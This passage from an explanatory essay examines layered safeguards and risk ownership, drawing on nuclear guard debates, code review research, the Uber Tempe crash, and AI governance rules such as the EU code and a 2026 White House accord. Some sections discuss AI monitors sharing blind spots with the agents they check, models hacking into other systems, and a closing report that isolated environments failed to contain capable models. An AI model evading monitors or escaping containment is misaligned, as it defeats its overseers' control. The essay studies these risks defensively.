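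Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend. The failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, probably because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The results may differ because one study used multiple-choice questions and the other used programs. Both studies used models well behind the best available in late 2026. It is therefore unclear whether failures become more alike as models improve, but both studies found that models from different developers share more mistakes than chance would produce.

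### What the layers share inside a company

Organisations usually try to make checks independent by giving them to different teams or suppliers. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that this separation is no longer enough when AI systems write, defend and test software. An engineering standard for independent verification requires separate technical work, management and funding. Two companies could meet all three requirements and still license the same model, or use different models trained on the same public code.

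Layers can also depend on the same instructions. If the written requirements for the search page omit the rule that customers may see only their own records, the monitor, the reviewer and the tests may all let through a change that exposes everyone's. Ghanem points out that adding checkers that use the same specification cannot correct the specification. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs avoid many of the blind spots that AI models share, but they too check the program against what somebody has written down.

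Other shared causes have nothing to do with AI. Suppose the software company has promised customers a new version by Friday. The monitoring team postpones an update, the reviewers skim and the release manager accepts explanations that would normally prompt more questions. Or suppose all three layers use the same list of database tables that contain customer records. If somebody forgets to add a new table, the monitor doesn't check it, the reviewers' checklist omits it and the release manager's screen shows no warning. A manager who thinks leaks are unlikely can weaken every layer by cutting their budgets. Social loafing is also a shared cause if each checker relaxes because the others are there.

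Trying to add protection can weaken all the layers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered more security at nuclear power plants. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports some evidence, from interviews with guards and other sources, that plants made existing guards work longer hours, hired new ones in a hurry with less training and weaker background checks, and held down pay. All the guards on a shift could then be tired or poorly trained.

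Ghanem proposes a way to measure how far a checker shares the builder's weaknesses. The company compares how often the checker misses flaws in the builder's work with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If the monitor misses 20 per cent of the coding agent's flaws but only 10 per cent of comparable flaws that engineers have planted, the ratio is two, which suggests that the monitor and the agent share blind spots. A ratio of one would suggest that they are independent. Nobody has measured whether builders, defenders and testers based on similar models all fail together, so Ghanem presents this claim as a hypothesis.

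### When an extra safeguard adds danger

In the beta-factor model, another layer is at worst useless, but Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that it can be harmful. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

First, an extra component can fail in a way that destroys the whole system. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of aircraft engines, which assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are violent enough to disable all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose also that each engine fails on one flight in 1,000. An aircraft with one engine then crashes on ten flights in 10,000. With two engines, it crashes on about eight, because it survives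 most of the milder failures but has two engines that could fail violently. With three, it crashes on about 12, more than with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

At nuclear sites, the equivalent of an engine fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and each added guard raises the chance of having one. Likewise, if the software company adds a monitor that can read every customer record, records could leak from that monitor too.

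Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a historical case from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* about the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force feared that if the base stopped reporting, commanders would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had failed, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling above the base so that the crew could look. The bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the base, the radar and its backup would have gone silent together, and the United States might have responded to an attack that had not happened.

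Sagan's other two mechanisms work through people's behaviour. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to cope, and organisations may use the extra safety as a reason to take more risk. Farnam Street's account of the Challenger disaster illustrates the second. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that one could hold if the other leaked. The managers who overruled their engineers had at first supported a delay, but a NASA official's reminder about the backup seal helped persuade them to launch. The cold had stiffened both seals, so the backup failed for the same reason as the main one.

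Bunn replied that Sagan had given a warning but had not shown that sites should stop adding guards. Sagan's result depended heavily on how he applied an assumed 15 per cent loss from shirking. He started with a guard who was 75 per cent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, which makes a force of six worthless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each addition, which makes five guards together about 92 per cent effective, compared with 56 per cent in Sagan's version. Nobody had public data to show which was closer to the truth.

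More guards can also make each guard more useful. Some guards told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a stronger force to be more willing to fight. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. A traitor who could be disastrous in a force of five might make little difference in a force of 20. Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure how performance changes with the size of the force.

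Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that an earlier article had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished failures that spread between components from those with a common external cause. This distinction affects which remedy works. A fireproof wall between two engines might stop a fire from spreading but would not help if both engines had the same contaminated fuel.

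Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation. Traitors among the guards made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Extra risk-taking alone did not reverse the gains from adding guards, but it left the site more exposed to a common-mode failure. Much of the decline follows from the simulation's assumption that a site's capacity to supervise its guards stayed the same however many it hired. A site that expanded its vetting and supervision along with its guard force might avoid the decline.

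### Who looks after independence?

The owner of a single layer has little reason to care whether it fails together with another one. Suppose the software company's reviewers miss 30 per cent of leaks and its monitor misses 15 per cent, independently of each other, so that together they miss 4.5 per cent. The head of monitoring then buys a better monitor that misses only 10 per cent, but those are mostly leaks that people also find hard to spot, and the reviewers miss 60 per cent of them. Now 6 per cent of leaks reach customers, a third more than before, even though the head of monitoring has improved the one number the company uses to judge the monitor.

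The head of code review could cause the same problem by letting reviewers start from the monitor's summary. They would get through more changes in a day but would tend to look where the monitor had looked. Neither owner has neglected their own safeguard. The loss of independence shows up only when somebody examines both layers together, so the risk owner, the chief technology officer, is responsible for keeping them independent.

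The officer could keep a record of what the layers have in common, including their models, suppliers, data, written requirements and managers. The head of monitoring would need the officer's agreement before switching to the model that the coding agent uses, even if that model was the best on the market. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that research funders should often prefer a technique that fails more frequently by itself if it fails for different reasons from the rest. An owner whose bonus depends on a single layer's success rate would be unlikely to choose such a technique.

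The officer also needs to know how often the layers fail together, which a small test cannot measure. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of leaks and the company plants 20, probably none will get past both, whether the monitors fail independently or a fifth of each one's misses have a shared cause. With 1,000 planted leaks, the company would expect about ten to get past both in the first case and about 26 in the second. Few companies can invent 1,000 realistic leaks, so most would have to rely partly on the record of shared causes and on careful study of the few real leaks that get past every layer.

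This argument for making one person responsible for keeping the layers independent is based on incentives, and neither the software experiments nor the dispute over guards tested it. But the chief technology officer may also cause the layers to fail together. The officer can insist on a different supplier for the monitor and also sets the launch date and the budgets. Moving a launch forward two weeks can take time away from every layer at once. The head of internal audit, who can go straight to the board, would have to report it when that happens.

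## What changes when one person is named

Whether naming an owner makes a company safer depends on what the owner and everyone else do afterwards. There is good experimental evidence that naming one person speeds up a shared task, and weaker evidence that it improves quality. The claim that it weakens other safeguards rests mostly on reasoning and a few cases.

### A named reviewer at Meta

The best evidence about speed comes from Meta, the company that owns Facebook. At least one engineer other than the author has to accept a code change there before it goes live. The author can ask particular colleagues for a review or send the change to a whole team, for example because it affects another team's code and the author doesn't know whom to ask. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* that changes sent to teams waited longer because each member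 could leave the review to somebody else.

In spring 2023 Meta randomly divided about 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When an author in either group sent a change only to a team, the software assigned it to that team as usual. For one group, the software also assigned the change to one person, picked at random from its three top-ranked reviewers. The ranking depended mainly on how long each candidate had recently spent looking at that author's work and how many reviews they had been assigned.

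Naming a reviewer cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6 per cent, or about 70 minutes for a change that would otherwise have taken ten hours. Rigby and colleagues detected no difference in how long reviewers spent on each review, so the named reviewers do not seem to have rushed. One engineer worried that these reviewers would neglect other work, but changes that already had an individual reviewer were not detectably delayed. Meta then adopted the system for every change sent only to a team.

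The random assignment and the large number of authors make this strong evidence about speed. But the researchers did not count the faults that reviewers found, and the circuit-board experiment suggests that viewing time is a poor substitute for that count. The trial also does not show why reviews got faster. People may have acted sooner because the job was now theirs, or the software may have sent the change to someone who already knew the author's work. Picking the named reviewer at random from the whole team would help separate these explanations.

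The trial also did not compare one safeguard with two. Meta needed only one acceptance in either group, so the team was a pool of people who could each do the same check. For the software company, the result supports naming the engineer who will review Tuesday's change, but it gives no reason to drop the monitor once that engineer is named.

### Does code with a main author have fewer faults?

Research on ownership and software quality usually uses "owner" to mean whoever has made the largest share of the changes to a piece of code, whether or not anyone appointed them or would hold them accountable.

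*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) studied the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, the researchers measured the top contributor's share of the changes and counted the minor contributors, those who had each made less than 5 per cent of them. Components with a dominant contributor tended to have fewer failures, and those with many minor contributors tended to have more. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023), the link with minor contributors remained after the researchers accounted for a component's size, its complexity and how much of its code had changed. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had found similar links in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox, though their strength varied.

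Attempts to repeat the Windows result have had mixed success. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, confirmed it for four Microsoft products and used ownership to predict which files had needed a bug fix. Typically, 74 per cent of the files they flagged had needed a fix, but they flagged only 38 per cent of the files that had needed one.

*Governing the Commons* (2024) describes a study of seven open-source projects in which ownership was related to faults but mattered less than the amount of code or the number of recent changes. The study found no effect for individual files. Greiler and colleagues objected that it had kept the 5 per cent threshold for minor contributors, which suits large components better than files. If four people each make a quarter of the changes to a file, nobody dominates it, yet none counts as a minor contributor.

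*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) covers nine projects at a company called Brightsquid. Files with a dominant contributor again had fewer bugs, but the number of minor contributors was only weakly related to bugs. On average, code size, complexity and amount of change explained about 58 per cent of the variation in bugs, and adding ownership measures raised this to about 70 per cent. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because adding measures to such a model never lowers the figure and three of the projects had fewer than a dozen files. Brightsquid had clear owners for customer requests rather than for files. It gave each request to a developer who knew the customer, which led many people to make small changes to the same files.

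These correlations don't show that a dominant contributor prevents faults. Difficult code may contain more faults and also need more people to work on it. Faulty code also attracts people to repair it, although Greiler and colleagues got similar results whether or not they counted bug fixes. Even if a dominant contributor does prevent faults, the reason may be that someone who wrote most of a file knows how it works, and a manager named as its owner may lack that knowledge.

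It can also be hard to tell from the records who the dominant contributor is. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024), in *Code Ownership*, compared two common methods on 25 releases of seven open-source systems. One counts the changes each developer made to a file during a release, and the other counts the current lines in the file that each developer was the last to edit. If Chris writes most of a file in a single change and Pat then makes ten small corrections, Pat is the main owner by the first count and Chris by the second. In five of the seven systems, the two methods identified entirely different developers for a typical file. A company that waits until after a leak to work out who owned the code could therefore choose the method that gives the answer it prefers.

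Relying on one expert also leaves a company exposed if that person leaves. These studies do not measure that risk, because they compare code while its main contributor is usually still around. At Brightsquid, the main contributor to a file had typically made more than 85 per cent of the changes, so one resignation could leave nobody who understood it well. Meta's older reviewer software kept recommending people because they had once edited the files, even after they had moved to other projects. Overlap reduces the risk, because a second engineer who regularly reviews the expert's work can take over later and may also catch some faults in the meantime.

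### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

Coding agents weaken the link between writing code and understanding it. An engineer may ask an agent to write a file, barely read it, and still be listed in the company's records as its main contributor.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks human review in open-source AI research projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of changes had such traces, which is a minimum estimate of AI use because some AI use leaves no trace.

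Reviewers who write fewer comments per line may be paying less attention to each line without doing less work overall. If a project had 2.83 times as much code and 46 per cent as many comments per line, its reviewers would write about 30 per cent more comments in total. This calculation is rough, because the comment rate covers only changes a person reviewed. But it suggests reviewers could be working harder and still falling behind, and naming an owner for each review would not fix that.

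Counting the problems reviewers find can also mislead whoever owns the review process. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor faults but no more serious ones. The head of code review could report a record number of corrections even though reviewers were no more likely to catch a leak.

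Programmers want a person to be responsible for AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. They said they paid close attention to the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and valued clear statements of who owned the code. They also said they were more likely to withhold approval of AI-written code if they were still unsure about it. These answers are self-reported, and a reviewer with 40 changes waiting may approve a doubtful one anyway.

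"The owner of an AI-written change" could mean several people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) distinguishes the code from the person responsible for prompting the AI, checking its output, submitting the change or maintaining the code. If four engineers split these jobs, each may think another has read the code properly. The paper calls for controlled studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to trust automation. Meta's trial took place before coding agents were common, so its finding that named reviewers did not rush may not hold for reviewers with several times as much to read.

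### How an owner could weaken other safeguards

Critics of named ownership can argue that it might weaken overlapping safeguards in four ways. Colleagues may stop checking for problems, the safeguards may become more alike, bad news may reach the owner and go no further, or the owner may cut checks that look like duplicates.

Colleagues who leave the task to the named person do no harm in the volunteer's dilemma, where one person's action is enough, but they can do harm when the task is to notice a fault. Suppose a reviewer finds 70 per cent of leaks and a curious teammate finds 20 per cent of the rest, for a total of 76 per cent. If naming the reviewer raises the reviewer's rate to 75 per cent but the teammate stops looking, the company catches slightly fewer leaks than before. Meta's teams stayed assigned after one person was named, but the published results do not show whether teammates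 then looked at fewer changes. Designating a safety lead improved most of the AI teams in the sepsis experiment, but those teams had little informal checking to lose.

An owner might make the safeguards alike by buying every tool from a trusted supplier, hiring reviewers with similar training and giving everyone the same checklist. This would make the safeguards cheaper to run and easier to explain to a regulator. The experiments with separately written programs did not vary who was in charge, so they cannot show that having one owner makes systems more similar. Separate owners might also end up with similar safeguards if each independently chose the most popular AI model.

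An owner who has a bonus or a reputation to protect may withhold bad news. If everyone reports suspected leaks to one manager, that manager can hide a problem from the board just by keeping quiet. Bad news can also fail to reach decision-makers when there is no single owner. The engineers' objection to the Challenger launch got lost among several layers of management, and at Cruise nobody seems to have been responsible for disclosure. Neither case shows whether naming an owner makes such failures more or less likely. Letting staff take concerns directly to the auditors or the board would help with or without an owner.

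Finally, an owner who cuts a duplicate check saves money immediately, while any resulting harm may come years later. Suppose removing the second reviewer causes one serious leak every five years on average, and managers stay in the job for two years. An owner who removes the reviewer has about a two-in-three chance of moving on before such a leak occurs. Holding former managers accountable, as the PRA did in the TSB case, reduces the temptation to make such cuts. Leaving the risk without an owner could make them more likely, because a finance director who never has to answer for leaks has even less reason to keep the second reviewer.

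Researchers could compare how many safeguards companies remove before and after naming a risk owner, to test whether ownership leads to cuts. The evidence here is a single case in which a company removed overlapping safeguards before a fatal crash.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explained the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

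The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, only 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that would soften the impact but not prevent it. Uber relied on the operator to act in such an emergency.

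The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

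Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to one person and used the freed staff to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as Cruise, used two people. The tablet could replace the second operator's laptop, but it could not spot a pedestrian or tell the driver to put a phone away. A company can mistake a safeguard for a duplicate if it compares the tasks in two job descriptions and overlooks the protection that comes from having another person there.

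Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down about six seconds before the crash and looking up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In less than a year, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

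Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did that job as well, so the person in charge of the tests was also supposed to judge whether they were safe.

Uber lost overlapping safeguards, but the case doesn't show that naming an owner caused this. Uber removed the second operator to run more cars and switched off the Volvo's automatic braking for technical reasons. Vasquez was responsible for watching the road, not for the risk of the whole test programme. The case therefore gives some support for a risk owner independent of the people running the tests.

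Uber moved in that direction after the crash. It set up a separate safety department, brought back the second operator as an extra monitor and installed cameras that warn operators who look away from the road. Its radar had been incompatible with the Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber changed the radar frequencies before it resumed testing nine months later, so the braking could stay on. It also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. With so many changes at once, it would be hard to tell how much each helped.

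### Who took the blame

The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A county attorney reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, and wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). The local office later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

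Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The NTSB described more duties, including recording unusual events on the tablet, which sometimes required her to look away from the road.

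In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them in a confusing situation that they had little practice in handling.

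The idea fits Vasquez only in part. She could have braked, and she broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. But the NTSB points out that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber's tests depended on a person doing that alone for long periods. Vasquez can deserve some of the blame but not all of it. Uber faced consequences too, since Arizona's governor stopped its tests there, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

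Supporters of named ownership can reply that someone in Vasquez's position is not the kind of owner they mean, because an owner should have the authority to prevent the harm, the information to see it coming and enough time to act. Vasquez could see the road and brake, but had only a few seconds to do so. A risk owner at Uber would have had about five months between the removal of the second operator and the crash. In that time, they could have noticed that operators kept using their phones, ordered regular checks of the recordings or put a second person back in the cars.

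This is a sensible standard for choosing an owner, but a company can easily ignore it. Suppose the software company makes each reviewer accountable for every AI-written change they approve, and gives them six minutes per change. The reviewers have the authority to reject a change, but not enough time to find out whether they should. If records leak, the company can blame the reviewer who approved the change, although the manager who set the workload had more power to prevent the leak. Britain's "reasonable steps" test gives managers some protection against this kind of blame. The company could protect its reviewers by letting them refuse to approve anything they have not had time to read, and making the head of code review accountable for the resulting backlog.

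## How AI laws and AI companies combine owners and overlap

Current AI rules specify in some detail who is accountable for a dangerous model, but most let companies decide how many safeguards it needs. When the rules require a second check, it is usually meant to test whether the existing safeguards work, not to add another safeguard against the same harm.

### Four jobs in the European code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties, and companies can comply in other ways instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement was to begin a year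 later. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Commitment 8 in the code's safety chapter divides the management of systemic risk into four jobs:

| Job | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
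| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether all this is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Under the code, the arrangement in the last column is presumed to be good enough, but a company may choose another. Small companies can have a single board member do the oversight.

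This is close to the three lines model, with a board committee on top. The people whose work creates the risk own it, because they know the model best and can change it. But they also have a stake in releasing it, so the code assigns monitoring to an executive without that stake. In the software company, the chief technology officer could own the risk of leaks, but another executive would have to monitor how well that officer managed it.

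The code allows more than one owner. A head of research and a head of product could each own part of the risk, although Schuett advised against this kind of split between top executives. Suppose the head of research judges a model safe to answer questions, and the head of product then connects it to customers' email. If the model forwards private messages to strangers, each executive can blame the other's decision. The company can prevent this by making one of them responsible for any risk not assigned to either.

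Under the code, boards should also make sure that owners have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not list the authority to stop a release, though the executives it refers to would often have that already. It also supports ways to report problems without going through the owner, by counting active internal reporting channels and a refusal to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities as signs of a healthy risk culture.

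A company that follows the code has to describe this division of responsibility in its safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A regulator could therefore find out quickly who owns a risk, but a customer might not.

Commitment 8 is about people and does not require two safeguards against any particular harm. Other parts of the code come closer to requiring this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must leave a safety margin in case somebody gets round their safeguards, and must give enough independent evaluators free access to their models after release. A developer could create that margin with several overlapping safeguards or with one it believes is very strong.

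### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act contains a rare legal requirement for two people to do the same check. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

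Either person can therefore prevent a wrongful arrest or accusation by refusing to confirm the match. As with code review, the second check adds less if the second person relies on the first person's approval. Because either can refuse, the two will also reject more correct matches than one person would.

Verifying a match "separately" does not necessarily stop the second person from seeing the first one's answer. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, and one of the two people can be the system's operator. Both people also start from a match the machine has proposed, as in the nurses' primed checks. To get the benefit of a blinded check, an organisation would have to hide the first person's answer from the second. It could also ask each person to pick the right face from several similar ones.

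EU or national law can set aside the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In these areas, someone who is misidentified can lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country. Police can reasonably object that waiting for a second officer might let a dangerous suspect escape, but that argument is much weaker when the suspect is already in custody or the footage is a week old. A narrower exception could drop the second check only when there is no time for it.

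The rule does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for the group that includes biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The Act also requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with suitable training, authority and support. It does not require them to make one person accountable for the result, so if two officers confirm a wrong match, each can say that the other agreed.

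### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies choose the accountable owner but requires them to follow the procedures they publish. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes their internal governance and how they use outsiders to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not require an outside audit or specify which executive must approve a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

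OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under the Californian law and the public summary of its framework under the European code. It includes a section on who is responsible for managing risk. If other developers also use one document for both, the stricter rule on ownership may in practice shape what they publish in both places. The disadvantage is that an omission in the shared document would affect both.

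SB 53 deals more directly with an owner who withholds bad news. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. They must share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any executive a report accuses of wrongdoing. A release manager could still ignore a warning, but would find it harder to keep it from the board.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

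Illinois goes further on outside checks with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company documented a safeguard but never put it into practice. But leading developers release new models every few months, so a company might train, sell and replace a model between two audits, and that model's safeguards would depend on the company's own staff.

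### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows its text closely. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking into other systems
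- an internal team that makes sure these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Like the three lines, these are not layers in the engineers' sense, because only the internal controls could stop a model while it is breaking into a hospital's computers. A company with one monitor and three groups checking that monitor would have four layers by the accord's count, but if the monitor missed the break-in, nothing else would stop it.

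The phrase "as intended" also limits what an assessment can find. An auditor who checks only whether a monitor works as designed would pass one whose design leaves a route to harm uncovered. It would be more useful to assess whether the controls together make serious harm unlikely enough, but the accord does not assign that task to anyone in particular.

It is also unclear who must make sure that the company fixes problems. The internal team and the board committee both have this duty, so each might wait for the other. A company can settle this by having the team make the repairs and the committee step in if the team misses a set deadline. The accord names no executive to own the risk, although the companies' leaders signed it personally.

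Those signatures have no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. He also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as self-regulation. The accord leaves room for Congress or the states to turn the promises into law later.

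Critics have focused on the outside assessments. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's objection is sound, though he runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards.

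The accord could have borrowed the European code's definition of an independent outsider, which requires having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. A strict reading might exclude an assessor that earns most of its income from one developer. That would protect independence but could leave few qualified assessors, since only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models.

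OpenAI has started to fill some of these gaps itself. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that four outside organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI also supports two Californian bills, one on standards for AI auditors and one on a wider system of independent safety assessments. Legal rules would have an advantage over the company's own protocols because OpenAI could not rewrite the law after an unwelcome finding.

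### Singapore's guidance on AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to divide responsibility for an AI agent among the leaders who set its goals and limits, the teams that build it, the security staff and the people who use it. It also advises organisations to agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what.

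This suits agents well, because the company that uses an agent often did not build the model inside it. But it spreads responsibility over several groups without requiring one person to own whatever is not assigned to any of them. The framework does recommend deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, and checking whether those approvals still work once people have grown used to trusting the agent. Few other rules include a check on whether human reviewers are still paying attention.

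### Who decides on a release

The three leading American developers have made different choices about who approves a new model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject these recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions, and the board can reverse them.

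It is clear who must answer for the decision. But the advisory group cannot block a release, so if the leadership wrongly rejects a warning, only the board can prevent the harm, and only if it learns of the disagreement in time. The company could add an overlapping safeguard by letting the advisory group delay a release until the board committee has heard its objection.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, before going ahead. This arrangement meets Mohsen and Naumov's standard of two-oversight if either the chief executive or the officer can refuse, but it is weaker in practice if the officer finds it hard to refuse the chief executive. The policy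 also let staff report the officer's conduct to the board.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief science officer understands the models and has the standing to object. The European code's preferred arrangement would let a research leader own the risk, but not serve as the executive who monitors how the company manages it.

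Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough, before general release. A governance body such as the company's AGI Safety Council has to find that argument adequate. A committee has more expertise than one executive, but the framework does not make any one person answerable for the committee's decision. Google may well have assigned that responsibility internally, but an outsider who wanted to question the decision would not know whom to ask.

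These documents describe procedures, and they go out of date quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

### Who can stop a model

Approving a release matters less if a model can cause harm during training. A July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed OpenAI that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

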